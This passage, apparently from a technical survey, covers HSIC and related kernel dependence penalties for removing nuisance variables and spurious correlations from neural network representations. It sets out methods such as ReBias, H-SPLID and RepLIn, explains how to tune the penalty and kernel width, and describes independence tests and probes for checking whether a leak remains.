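The experiments tested shifts in the input. On simulated data with 100 variables and 32 to 8,192 training cases, the HSIC loss did about as well as squared error when the noise was normal, and about as well as absolute error when the noise had a Laplace distribution, which suits absolute error. On shifted inputs, it did better than the loss that did not match the noise, so it is useful when the noise distribution is unknown.

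The results on real data were mixed. Greenfeld and Shalit predicted hourly bike rentals from four weather variables, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. Their linear model had a lower residual variance than least squares in six of eight tests, but five of those reductions were 0.2 or less, on variances between 23 and 39. The average variance over all eight tests was 29.9 for both methods.

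The gains were clearer on microscope images of mouse cells, where an 11-layer network had to identify which of seven fluorescent proteins stained each cell. On images from a different day and microscope, accuracy was 95.3% with the HSIC loss and 93.8% with cross-entropy. On new images from the same plates as the training data, the figures were 99.2% and 98.4%. The HSIC loss also helped three networks trained on upright handwritten digits to recognise digits rotated by up to 45 degrees. Every network still lost a lot of accuracy on the rotated digits.

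### Training against a deliberately limited model

Sometimes people can describe a nuisance in general terms but have no record of it for each case. For example, they may suspect that an image network relies on texture instead of shape. ReBias (Bahng et al., 2020) trains a second network that can use only texture and penalises the main network for depending on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "be different" supervision.

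The objective for the main network f is

prediction error of f + λ · max over g in G of HSIC(f(X), g(X)),

where G is the set of limited networks. The design of G contains the assumption about the nuisance, which has two parts. Some network in G must be able to recover the nuisance from the image, and no network in G may learn anything about the useful features beyond what the nuisance reveals. Image networks examine small patches of pixels, and a network restricted to very small patches can recognise colours and textures but not large shapes.

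Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiments using the original code. For each batch, the program first updates f to lower the sum of its prediction error and λ times the HSIC. It then updates g to lower its prediction error while raising the HSIC, so that g keeps learning whatever it shares with f.

Their main test used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, which appeared behind it in a fixed share of the training images. In the test images, the colour gave no information about the digit. The main network had four layers that processed patches of 7 by 7 pixels. The limited network processed one pixel at a time and averaged the results over the image, so it could measure how much of each colour was present but not where. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

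| Training images with the digit's usual colour | Ordinary training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

The original experiments covered only the first four rows, and the new results agreed with them to within one percentage point. Chakraborty and Das also tested weaker associations and found that ReBias helped only when almost every training image had the usual colour. At 99% and below, ordinary training did slightly better.

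The lack of improvement may be because the penalty is marginal. When 99% of the images have the usual colour, the limited network's output nearly determines the digit, so an accurate main network cannot satisfy the penalty, as in the bird example. But the differences in the lower rows are under half a point, so they could also be due to chance.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the results on photographs. In the original experiment on nine classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ReBias raised accuracy from 24.9% to 29.6% on a set of especially difficult images. In the reproduction, training failed after the first pass through the data. Their graphics card could hold batches of only 16 photographs instead of 128. They tried adding up the gradients from eight batches before each update, which works for ordinary losses but did not help here. The original researchers confirmed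 that HSIC needs a large batch. The penalty depends on comparing pairs of photographs, and eight batches of 16 contain 960 pairs, while one batch of 128 contains 8,128.

ReBias also removes only the nuisances that the limited network can detect. Chakraborty and Das point out that a network restricted to small patches would not help against a misleading shape or an object in the background. The limited network can also detect useful features, such as the stripes that help identify a zebra, which are a texture but not a nuisance.

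### Penalising dependence on the whole input

Another approach is to penalise dependence on the entire input and rely on the labels to preserve whatever is useful. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, introduced an objective of this kind. For each layer of a network, with output φ(X), training minimises

HSIC(X, φ(X)) − β · HSIC(Y, φ(X)),

where β sets how much the label counts. Ma and colleagues were looking for a way to train networks without backpropagation, the usual method of passing error signals back through the layers. They reported accuracy comparable to ordinary training on three standard image collections. Later researchers added the two terms to the ordinary loss to make networks more robust, a method called HBaR.

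This approach assumes that the nuisance is whatever does not help to predict the label. This describes noise well, but not a spurious correlation. In the bird example, if the kernels only check whether two values are the same, HSIC with the label is 0.16 for the background and 0.12 for the blurry shape, so the label term favours the background.

The input term may have the opposite effect. A typical kernel on images compares them pixel by pixel, so two photographs with similar backgrounds get a high similarity score even if the birds differ. The term could then penalise encoding a large feature like the background more than a small one like a beak, regardless of which is the nuisance.

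### Splitting the representation into two blocks

H-SPLID, a more recent method based on the HSIC bottleneck, divides the representation into a salient block φ_s, which the final layer uses, and a non-salient block φ_n, which it ignores. Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, add four terms to the prediction error:

- the squared distance of each case's salient features from the average for its class;
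- the squared distance of its non-salient features from the average for all cases;
- HSIC(X, φ_s), which discourages the salient block from recording more of the image than it needs;
- HSIC(Y, φ_n), which discourages the non-salient block from containing information about the label.

After each pass through the data, a formula decides which block each coordinate belongs to. Let T be the coordinate's total squared deviation from its overall average, W its squared deviation from the averages of the classes, and λ_n and λ_s the weights of the two distance terms. The coordinate gets the score

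m = λ_n · T / (λ_s · W + λ_n · T),

and ends up in the salient block if m is above 0.5. A coordinate therefore counts as salient when the label explains enough of its variation.

Suppose the encoder in the bird example has one coordinate for the background and one for the blurry shape. Per photograph, T is 0.25 for both, while W is 0.09 for the background and 0.1275 for the shape. If λ_s is 2.5 times λ_n, the background scores 0.53 and the shape 0.44. The formula would put the background in the salient block and the shape in the other block. The term HSIC(Y, φ_n) would then push the encoder to discard the shape, because the shape predicts the label.

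So the labels determine which block is treated as the nuisance, and the choice can be wrong when the nuisance predicts the labels better than the other block does. Miklautz and colleagues note a related limitation, that the method needs training data in which the features of each class appear in varied contexts. If a feature always occurs in the same context, only outside knowledge can separate the two.

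They also proved a bound on how much the network's output changes, on average, when someone alters the input slightly. The bound grows with the size of the alteration, the number of salient coordinates and the dependence between the input and the salient block. It applies only to small alterations, so it does not cover replacing a whole background.

Several experiments used adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels chosen to mislead a network. In one, the network had to name the left digit in an image of two digits. Attacking only the right digit reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.9% to 31.8%, and H-SPLID's from 97.1% to 87.5%. On photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, a standard attack on the whole background reduced accuracy to 34.4% with ordinary training, 39.9% with HBaR and 57.5% with H-SPLID. A stronger attack, which changed each pixel by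 no more than the standard one, reduced accuracy to 26.4%, 31.4% and 52.6%. Removing either the distance terms or the HSIC terms from H-SPLID lowered its accuracy under the standard attack to about 43%, so both contributed.

The most relevant tests for spurious correlations used photographs with altered or unusual backgrounds. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on two other collections.

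| Training | Original photograph | Random background | Background removed | Animal in usual setting | Animal in unusual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| HBaR | 73.6% | 53.8% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 58.5% |
| Sparse activations | 74.8% | 56.4% | 62.9% | 80.7% | 58.1% |
| H-SPLID | 76.7% | 59.5% | 64.5% | 80.3% | 60.6% |

Sparse activations, an older technique that pushes most of the representation's coordinates towards zero, uses no dependence measure but did better than HBaR on random backgrounds. H-SPLID did better than both, reducing the accuracy lost to random backgrounds from 22.8 points to 17.2. With real animals, however, its accuracy gap between usual and unusual settings was 19.7 points, compared with 19.9 for ordinary training. H-SPLID was about two points more accurate than ordinary training in both settings, which looks like a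 general improvement rather than less reliance on the setting.

### Using a coarse label for many unrecorded nuisances

A split representation is easier to control if some label identifies the nuisance block. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking*, used such a label for activity recognition, where a model tells from wearable-sensor data whether someone is, say, running or cycling. People's movements differ with their height, weight, age and habits. The model received none of these as labels, but it did receive a label for the group of people that each recording came from.

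The network's first layers feed two branches, one that predicts the activity and one that predicts the group. An HSIC penalty discourages dependence between the two branches' features, and only the activity branch is used after training. The method therefore needs a nuisance label, but a coarse one can stand in for many unrecorded differences between people. This assumes that the differences that matter appear as differences between the groups. In other tests, the label was the sensor's position on the body or the data set the recording came from.

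Xiong and colleagues tested each model on a group left out of its training data. Their method averaged 84.9% accuracy over three data sets, compared with 75.7% for ordinary training and 81.0% for the best earlier method. On one of these data sets, with eight people in four groups, removing the HSIC penalty lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 87.0%. Replacing it with a penalty on correlations gave 90.5%.

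The researchers computed HSIC with linear kernels after scaling each feature vector to length one, so it measures only covariances between the scaled features. Its advantage over the correlation penalty is therefore not evidence that it detected nonlinear dependence. HSIC also left some differences between people in place. In a plot of the features from a model trained with HSIC but without the other additions, each activity still formed separate clusters for different groups. The clusters mixed only after the researchers also trained the model to give similar features for a recording and an artificially altered version of it.

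### Penalising dependence only where someone set the nuisance

In some data, the nuisance is independent of the label because someone set it by hand, which is called an intervention. For example, a researcher could toss a coin to decide whether to paste each cut-out bird onto water or land. Like reweighting, this makes bird and background independent, so a perfect bird detector satisfies a marginal penalty.

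*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) introduces RepLIn, a method that uses a mixture of ordinary and intervened data. RepLIn learns one representation for a variable A and another for a variable B that A normally influences. It penalises the normalised HSIC between the two representations only on the intervened data, where someone has set B. Another term rewards linear dependence between each representation and its own variable, because otherwise the representations could contain nothing useful and still satisfy the penalty.

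The method needs nuisance labels, because it uses the values of both variables and a record of which cases were intervened on. The intervention replaces the assumption about where the link between label and nuisance came from, because the researcher knows that the intervened cases have no such link.

The penalty alone does not determine which representation records which variable. Sreekumar and Boddeti analysed linear models with one noisy measurement of A and one of B. The two representations are uncorrelated on the intervened data whether each uses its own variable's measurement or the other's. The swapped version can predict well on ordinary data, where A and B are correlated, and fails only on the intervened data.

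They proved that the correct version has a lower training error if there is enough intervened data and the variances of the variables and the noise meet a second condition. If B is normally w times A, an intervened share of at least 1 − 1/|w| is enough, which is half the data when w is 2. A smaller share may also work.

Their main test used 40,000 simulated points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determined the blade and B the distance from the centre, and in the ordinary data B always equalled A. The distance was easier to learn than the curved blades. With 1% intervened data, an ordinary network predicted A correctly for almost every ordinary case but for only 58.6% of intervened ones, slightly below the 60% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The next table shows accuracy for A on intervened cases in the full comparison, averaged over five runs.

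| Training | 50% intervened | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary, with more weight on intervened cases | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Best of six other robust methods | 80.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| RepLIn, with the same weighting | 88.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

The second and fourth rows show that adding the extra terms worked better than weighting alone, even when only 400 of the 40,000 cases were intervened on.

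This did not hold in a harder test with five variables, in which the researchers intervened on three of them, one at a time. They predicted one of the remaining variables while intervening on a variable that it influenced. With 50% intervened data, RepLIn raised accuracy from 79.7% to 95.4%. With 30%, the gain was only 2.6 points, and with 10%, RepLIn was 1.8 points worse than weighting alone. The intervened data was split among the three kinds of intervention, which may be why the method needed more of it.

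The researchers also tried to predict whether people in photographs were smiling without relying on their gender, and whether online comments were toxic without relying on whether they mentioned women. In both tasks, the relative loss of accuracy between ordinary and intervened cases was smaller than with weighting alone, by 4 to 7 percentage points on the photographs. The researchers imitated the interventions by choosing labelled examples so that the two variables in each task were independent, which anyone with both labels could do without an experiment.

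## Setting the penalty's strength and kernel

A dependence penalty adds several settings to ordinary training: the weight λ, the kernel's width, the batch size, the layer to penalise and the rule for choosing which trained model to keep. A poor choice can leave information about the background in the representation or remove information about the bird.

### The weight λ

People usually choose a setting by training several models and keeping the most accurate one on validation data (labelled cases held out from training). If the validation data resemble the training data, this method favours a λ near zero, as in the bird example.

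| Model | λ | Validation accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | Too low | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Follows the blurry shape | Suitable | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always answers "waterbird" | Too high | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Weighted accuracy uses the same weights as reweighted training, so here it is the average accuracy over the four groups of photographs. It is higher for the shape model. Computing it requires only a record of the backgrounds in the validation set, not photographs from the new site.

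Validation needs enough photographs with mismatched backgrounds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an experiment whose validation set had only two cases from the minority groups. The model with the best average group accuracy in validation scored 76.6% on the test data, while a variant with a lower validation score would have scored 81.1%. If 20 candidate models each classified two such cases by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one would get both right is over 99%.

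Published comparisons often avoid having to choose λ, the penalty's strength. Pogodin and colleagues, for example, chose the learning rate and training length without a penalty, using ordinary validation data, then plotted the error on shifted test data for a range of λ values. These plots show how well the best λ performs, but someone without shifted data could not use them to find it.

A very large λ leads to a constant predictor, which satisfies any dependence penalty. This can happen even though the shape model also has zero conditional dependence, because the usual HSIC estimate is slightly above zero even under independence. Suppose the shape model's representation is 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", and the program splits batches of 64 by label. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the estimates for the two labels add up to about 0.0011 on average. The constant predictor has zero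 penalty but makes 35 percentage points more errors, so its total loss is lower once λ exceeds about 300. Real encoders also retain some true dependence, which can make this threshold much lower.

For example, the over-regularised MNLI models of Veitch and colleagues gave every sentence pair the same label. Such a model labels every pair correctly in two of the six groups (three labels, with and without a negation word) and no pairs correctly in the other four, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The failure does not show in the penalty, which has its ideal value when predictions are constant. Traeuble and colleagues, whose combined penalty broke down at λ = 5, checked after every ten passes through the data whether their model predicted each concept better than always giving the most common answer would.

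A good λ for one kernel may be useless for another. If the representations are close together compared with the kernel width σ, the squared MMD is approximately

‖difference between the two groups' average representations‖² / σ².

A difference of 1 then gives 0.01 at a width of 10 and 0.000001 at a width of 1,000. To add 10 to the loss, the penalty needs a λ of 1,000 in the first case and 10 million in the second. *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2019) makes the same point about kernel width and the number of dimensions, and recommends standardising the MMD so that values of λ are comparable. Behnam and Wang similarly divide HSIC by its empirical standard deviation.

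### How shrinking the representation defeats a fixed kernel

The kernel width determines which distances count as large. Ma and colleagues note that a Gaussian kernel barely changes with distance when points are very close together or very far apart. A network can use this to lower the penalty without losing any information.

In the four-photograph example, the representation is (−1, 1, 0, 0), with the first two photographs on water, and HSIC is 0.044 at a width of 1. If the encoder divides every value by ten, the representation becomes (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). The similarities now add up to 7.96040 for pairs with the same background and 7.96010 for pairs with different backgrounds, so HSIC is

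½ · (7.96040 − 7.96010) / 16 ≈ 0.000009.

The penalty has fallen by a factor of almost 5,000, but the background is still obvious because zero means land and any other value means water. The next layer can multiply its input by ten and make exactly the same predictions as before.

The Hessian penalty, which discourages the coordinates of a representation from interacting in their effect on a model's output, has the same weakness. *Tripod* (2024) proves that rescaling alone can reduce this penalty, but does not affect a normalised version.

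For HSIC, there are three common remedies:

- Set the width to the median distance between the representations in the batch. For the four photographs, this is 1 before shrinking and 0.1 after.
- Standardise the representation over the batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
- Use normalised HSIC.

The table shows how well each works on the four photographs.

| Penalty | Original | Shrunk tenfold |
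|---|---|---|
| HSIC, width 1 | 0.044 | 0.000009 |
| HSIC, median width | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| HSIC, width 1, standardised representation | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Normalised HSIC, width 1 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| Normalised HSIC, median width | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Normalised HSIC is not enough by itself here, because the background changes the representation's spread, not its average. As the representation shrinks, the numerator falls faster than the denominator, so shrinking still lowers the penalty. If the background changed the average, the two would fall at about the same rate. Traeuble and colleagues combine normalised HSIC with the median width. They treat the width as a constant when computing the gradient, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by increasing the width until all similarities approached 1.

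None of these remedies stops the encoder from shrinking only the part of the representation that records the background. Suppose the representation has a second coordinate that is unrelated to the background and typically differs by 1 between photographs. If the encoder shrinks only the first coordinate, the median distance stays near 1 and HSIC again falls below 0.00001. Standardising each coordinate separately prevents this. But an encoder could store the sum of the large signal and the small background signal in one coordinate and their difference in another. Both coordinates would then have an ordinary spread, and subtracting one from the other would recover the background. A low HSIC therefore means that the background explains little of the variation in the representation, but a later layer may still recover it.

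### Choosing the width

If the kernel width is very small, each case resembles only itself and the estimate is mostly noise. If it is very large, all cases look alike and the kernel compares little more than averages. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses HSIC to check whether a model has forgotten part of its training data, and reports that the width significantly affected accuracy. It considers setting the width to the median distance or to the square root of the number of dimensions.

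The median rule is a reasonable default, but it can fail. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) found it ineffective for models with high-dimensional inputs because of numerical instability. The rule also fails when most of the representations in a batch are identical. For example, if a perfect detector outputs only 0 or 1 and 20% of the birds are waterbirds, about two thirds of the pairs have distance zero. The median distance is then zero and the kernel is undefined, so the program needs a minimum width.

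An alternative is to sum penalties with several kernel widths. This covers a wider range of distances, but the terms should be standardised first so that no single width dominates.

Within a sensible range, the kernel's exact width seems to matter little. *FairSplit* (2026) applied an HSIC penalty to a task with face photographs and measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Every width from 2 to 10 reduced this gap by 53% to 65% compared with ordinary training. A Matérn kernel, which is also smooth, gave nearly the same results as the Gaussian. A Laplace kernel reduced the gap by only 33% at the same λ, though it might do better with a different λ.

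Outside that range, the results can be very bad. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* tested a related kernel penalty on the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income and the protected attribute is sex. Accuracy was between 77% and 85.5% for kernel widths from 2 to 20, but 24.8% for widths of 0.5 and 1. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so the model probably predicted a high income for nearly everyone. It still ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85, so checking only the AUC would have missed the failure.

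### Batch size and the penalised layer

A larger batch makes the penalty less noisy. This matters more when λ is large, because λ multiplies the noise as well as the dependence.

Conditional penalties need the largest batches because they compare only cases that share a label. In Makar and colleagues' bird experiments, models trained with the weighted marginal penalty were far more accurate than those trained with a conditional MMD penalty when batches had 16 cases. The conditional models' AUROC also varied more between runs at every batch size. On the chest X-rays, the conditional penalty gave an AUROC of 0.71 under shift and 0.73 on familiar data, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for the weighted marginal penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches explain this gap too, but they did not test batch size on the X-rays.

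Shrinking is much less useful when the penalty applies to the model's output instead of its representation, because no later layer can undo the scaling. Smaller outputs would change the predictions and usually raise the prediction error. Veitch and colleagues apply the MMD to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. They avoid the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the prediction. However, penalising the output can leave information about the background in the representation, which matters if someone later trains a new final layer on it.

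The table shows how much the settings vary between studies.

| Study | Penalty applied to | Kernel width | Batch size | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | Representation | 10, 100 or 1,000 | Several | 10³, 10⁵ or 10⁷ |
| Veitch and colleagues | Log-probabilities | 10 | 1,024 | 0 to 128 |
| Pogodin and colleagues, images | Predicted value | 0.1 in most tests | 256 or 1,024 | A range for each method |
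| Traeuble and colleagues | Two parts of the representation | Median of each batch | 512 | 0.5 to 10 |

Published values of λ are a poor guide to a new problem. They differ by a factor of more than a million, partly because the kernels differ. Even with the same normalised penalty, Traeuble and colleagues got their best results at λ = 0.5 on simulated cells and λ = 10 on real ones.

### Choosing which model to keep

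The rule for stopping training can also favour a model that relies on the nuisance variable. Veitch and colleagues stopped training when the prediction error on validation data had not improved for ten checks. If those data resemble the training data, this rule may stop training while the model still relies on the nuisance. Traeuble and colleagues kept the version with the lowest total validation loss, including the penalty. This works for choosing between versions trained with the same λ, but the totals for different values of λ are not comparable.

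The penalty can also overfit because, unlike a penalty on the size of a network's weights, its value depends on the data used to compute it. A flexible encoder can arrange the representations of its training photographs so that their distributions match across the two backgrounds, without doing the same for new photographs. The penalty on the training data then underestimates the true dependence.

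For this reason, Makar and colleagues select models in two steps:

1. Divide the validation data into five parts, compute the weighted MMD on each, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Discard the model if p < 0.05.
2. Among the remaining models, choose the one with the best weighted performance.

They compared this procedure with choosing the most accurate model directly. When models were trained on birds whose backgrounds matched 90% of the time, the two-step procedure did better with both weighted and unweighted penalties, especially on the test sets least like the training data. With unweighted measures, the two-step procedure selected a model that was fairly robust but inaccurate.

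The first step wrongly treats a lack of evidence for dependence as evidence of independence. Suppose one model has an average MMD of 0.02 over the five parts, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its t-statistic is 8.9, above the threshold of 2.8, so the test discards it. Another model has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Its t-statistic is 2.5, so it passes, although its measured dependence is five times as large. A smaller validation set makes the estimates noisier, so more models with substantial dependence pass. A very large one can make the test reject every model, because no real network reaches exactly zero dependence.

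The test may also make the opposite error and reject a model that has no dependence, because the usual MMD estimate, like the usual HSIC estimate, is above zero on average even under independence. An unbiased estimate avoids this.

A better rule is to set a tolerance in advance and keep a model only if the upper confidence limit of its dependence is below that tolerance. In the example above, the 95% upper limits are about 0.025 and 0.19, so a tolerance of 0.05 keeps the first model and rejects the second. The kernel width for this measurement should be set by the same rule for every model, whatever width was used in training. Otherwise, a model trained with a very wide kernel could pass because that kernel detects little besides differences between averages.

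### A procedure for the bird example

Suppose there are 10,000 labelled photographs, with matching backgrounds in 90% of them. The following procedure uses a conditional penalty.

1. Hold out 2,000 photographs for validation. About 100 will be waterbirds on land and 100 landbirds on water. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the weighted accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.
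2. Train with λ = 0 to choose the learning rate and training length, and record this model's accuracy and dependence on the validation data for comparison.
3. Add normalised HSIC within each kind of bird. Standardise the representation, set the width to the median distance in the batch, treat it as a constant in the gradient and give it a minimum value.
4. Use batches of 256, with 64 photographs from each combination of bird and background.
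5. Train with λ at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30, using at least three random seeds for each. Weighted accuracy should rise from about 50% towards 85%, and return to 50% if λ becomes too large.
6. Check accuracy in all four groups. A model that fails on both mismatched groups is following the background and needs a higher λ. One that fails on both groups of the same bird is giving a constant answer and needs a lower λ.
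7. Compute the dependence on five parts of the validation data with an unbiased estimate. Discard models whose upper confidence limit exceeds the tolerance, which could be a tenth of the value at λ = 0.
8. Keep the model with the highest weighted accuracy. If several are within two or three percentage points of one another, choose the one with the lowest dependence on the validation data.

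## Checking that the dependence is gone

A model with a low penalty and good validation scores may still depend on the background. There are three claims someone might want to make about it:

- The representation no longer reveals the background.
- The predictions do not change when someone alters the background.
- The accuracy holds where the link between bird and background is different.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if a representation contains the background but the final layer ignores it, changing the background never changes the predictions. All the checks need new cases that nobody used for training or for choosing λ, because picking the model with the lowest measured dependence partly favours models whose dependence was underestimated by chance.

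### Testing independence on held-out data

An HSIC value means little until we know what values to expect without dependence. A permutation test finds out by shuffling the nuisance. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, describe the version for marginal independence. For conditional independence, the program can work within each kind of bird:

1. Compute HSIC between representation and background among the waterbirds and among the landbirds, and add the two values.
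2. Shuffle the backgrounds at random within each kind of bird and compute the sum again.
3. Repeat the shuffling until there are 999 shuffled values.
4. Find the share of all 1,000 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value.

If the representation is conditionally independent of the background given the kind of bird, every assignment of these backgrounds to birds of the same kind is equally likely, so the p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Shuffling backgrounds across both kinds would instead test marginal independence, and a perfect bird detector would fail that test on data like the training data.

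Such a test is weak on a small sample like the four photographs used earlier. There are six ways to choose which two are on water, and all six give an HSIC of at least 0.044, so the p-value is 1. With 64 photographs in the same pattern, the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles allow.

Extra noise dimensions make dependence harder for HSIC to detect, so a high p-value is also weak evidence of independence when the representation has many dimensions. In an experiment with added noise dimensions, Xu and colleagues trained a network to choose the kernel on one part of the data, then tested on another part. Their test needed far fewer samples to detect the dependence than one using a Gaussian kernel of median width.

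### Training a new classifier to recover the nuisance

Another check is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from the representation. If the probe beats chance on new cases, the representation still contains information about the background.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the check needs a newly trained probe. They trained small text networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the representation. By the end of training, the adversary was right about half the time, which is chance. The table shows the accuracy of new probes trained on the finished representations.

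| Main task and attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. It probably succeeded because the encoder had stopped changing, whereas the adversary had faced an encoder that was still being trained to defeat it. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the probe's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%, so checking only on the training data would have understated the leak. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and groups of several adversaries reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

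These were one-layer networks from 2018, but the problem persists. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training.

HSIC penalties don't depend on a particular adversary, but they need the same check. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used HSIC to remove gender or race from language model representations. They then tried to recover the removed attribute with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. Their method brought this accuracy close to the level of always guessing the most common group. On representations from a fine-tuned BERT model, the best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above that level.

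Using several kinds of probe matters because they find different leaks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives these accuracies for recovering a removed attribute:

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets (mention) | Race, tweets (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: always the most common group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
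| Gaussian-kernel classifier | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

In the middle column of accuracies, using only the network would have revealed a leak of 2.8 percentage points, while nearest neighbours revealed one of 7.2.

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, and that failure to find a property is weak evidence that it is absent. Two useful controls are the same probe trained on the λ = 0 representation and one trained on shuffled backgrounds. If φ(X) is independent of Z, no classifier can beat chance on new cases. A claim of independence is therefore unaffected by the common objection that powerful probes may compute the property instead of reading it off the representation.

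### Why the probe needs balanced data

On data like the training data, a probe can predict the background from a perfect bird detector's output 90% of the time, by guessing "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird. This accuracy doesn't mean that the conditional penalty has failed. The probe therefore needs test data with equal numbers of images in all four combinations of bird and background, so that the two are unrelated.

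The probe's training data should be balanced too. Suppose one representation records only the kind of bird, while another also contains a trace of the background that is right 75% of the time. If bird and background match in 90% of the probe's training data, the most accurate rule is to follow the bird whenever it disagrees with the trace. The table shows the probe's accuracy in each case.

| Probe's training data | Probe's test data | Bird only | Bird and trace of background |
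|---|---|---|---|
| 90% matching | 90% matching | 90% | 90% |
| 90% matching | Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced | Balanced | 50% | 75% |

The leak is visible only in the last row. Elazar and Goldberg balanced both sets for this reason, even when the encoder's training data were unbalanced.

The problem can arise even when the background can be predicted perfectly from the representation. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied linear probes that separate two groups by the widest possible margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. They proved that such a probe also uses the label's features if those features separate the cases nearest the boundary.

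For example, let the bird coordinate be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Let the background coordinate be 1 on water and −1 on land when bird and background match, but 2 and −2 when they don't. The background coordinate alone separates water from land perfectly, with a margin of 1. Giving the bird coordinate half as much weight as the background coordinate widens the margin to 3/√5 (about 1.34), so the probe uses both coordinates.

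More recent work has found similar behaviour in practice. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a probe for buildings made mistakes that suggested it was relying on the sky. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to recover gender from language models' representations. When they strongly associated gender with sentence topic in the training data, the probe's AUC on balanced data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. Each figure came from a single random sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

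### How large a leak the probe can find

A probe at chance level may simply have had too few cases. Hai and Li treat the check as a calculation of statistical power. If there is no leak and the test set has n₁ cases on water and n₀ on land, the standard deviation of the AUC is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)).

A held-out set of 2,000 bird photographs has about 100 waterbirds on land and 100 landbirds on water, so a balanced subset can have at most 400. Training the probe on half of them leaves 200 for testing, which gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.041. The measured AUC must exceed about 0.57 to be significant at the 5% level, and it has an 80% chance of doing so if the true AUC is about 0.60.

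Reusing data through cross-validation helps, but it can raise the test's false alarm rate. Hai and Li applied their procedure to pure noise, where every detection is a false alarm. Treating five repeated splits of the same data as independent gave false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. They corrected this by averaging the five results and multiplying the standard deviation above by 1.4.

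A representation can reveal the nuisance variable perfectly in some examples and still give a modest AUC. Suppose the background is visible in only 30% of photographs and the representation records it perfectly in those. If we pair a random water photograph with a random land one, neither background is visible in 49% of pairs, and the ranking is right half the time. In the other 51%, it can be right every time. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li measured AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% of their sentences mentioned a demographic group, compared with 1.0 when all of them did.

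A representation can also leak a nuisance variable that the model does not use for its output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted by ordinary least squares tend to pick out directions with little variation, which the model may not use. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes models whose predictions met a fairness criterion even though classifiers found by automated search could still recover the protected attribute from the representation. Such leakage matters if, for example, a hospital shares the representations.

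### Altering the nuisance in individual cases

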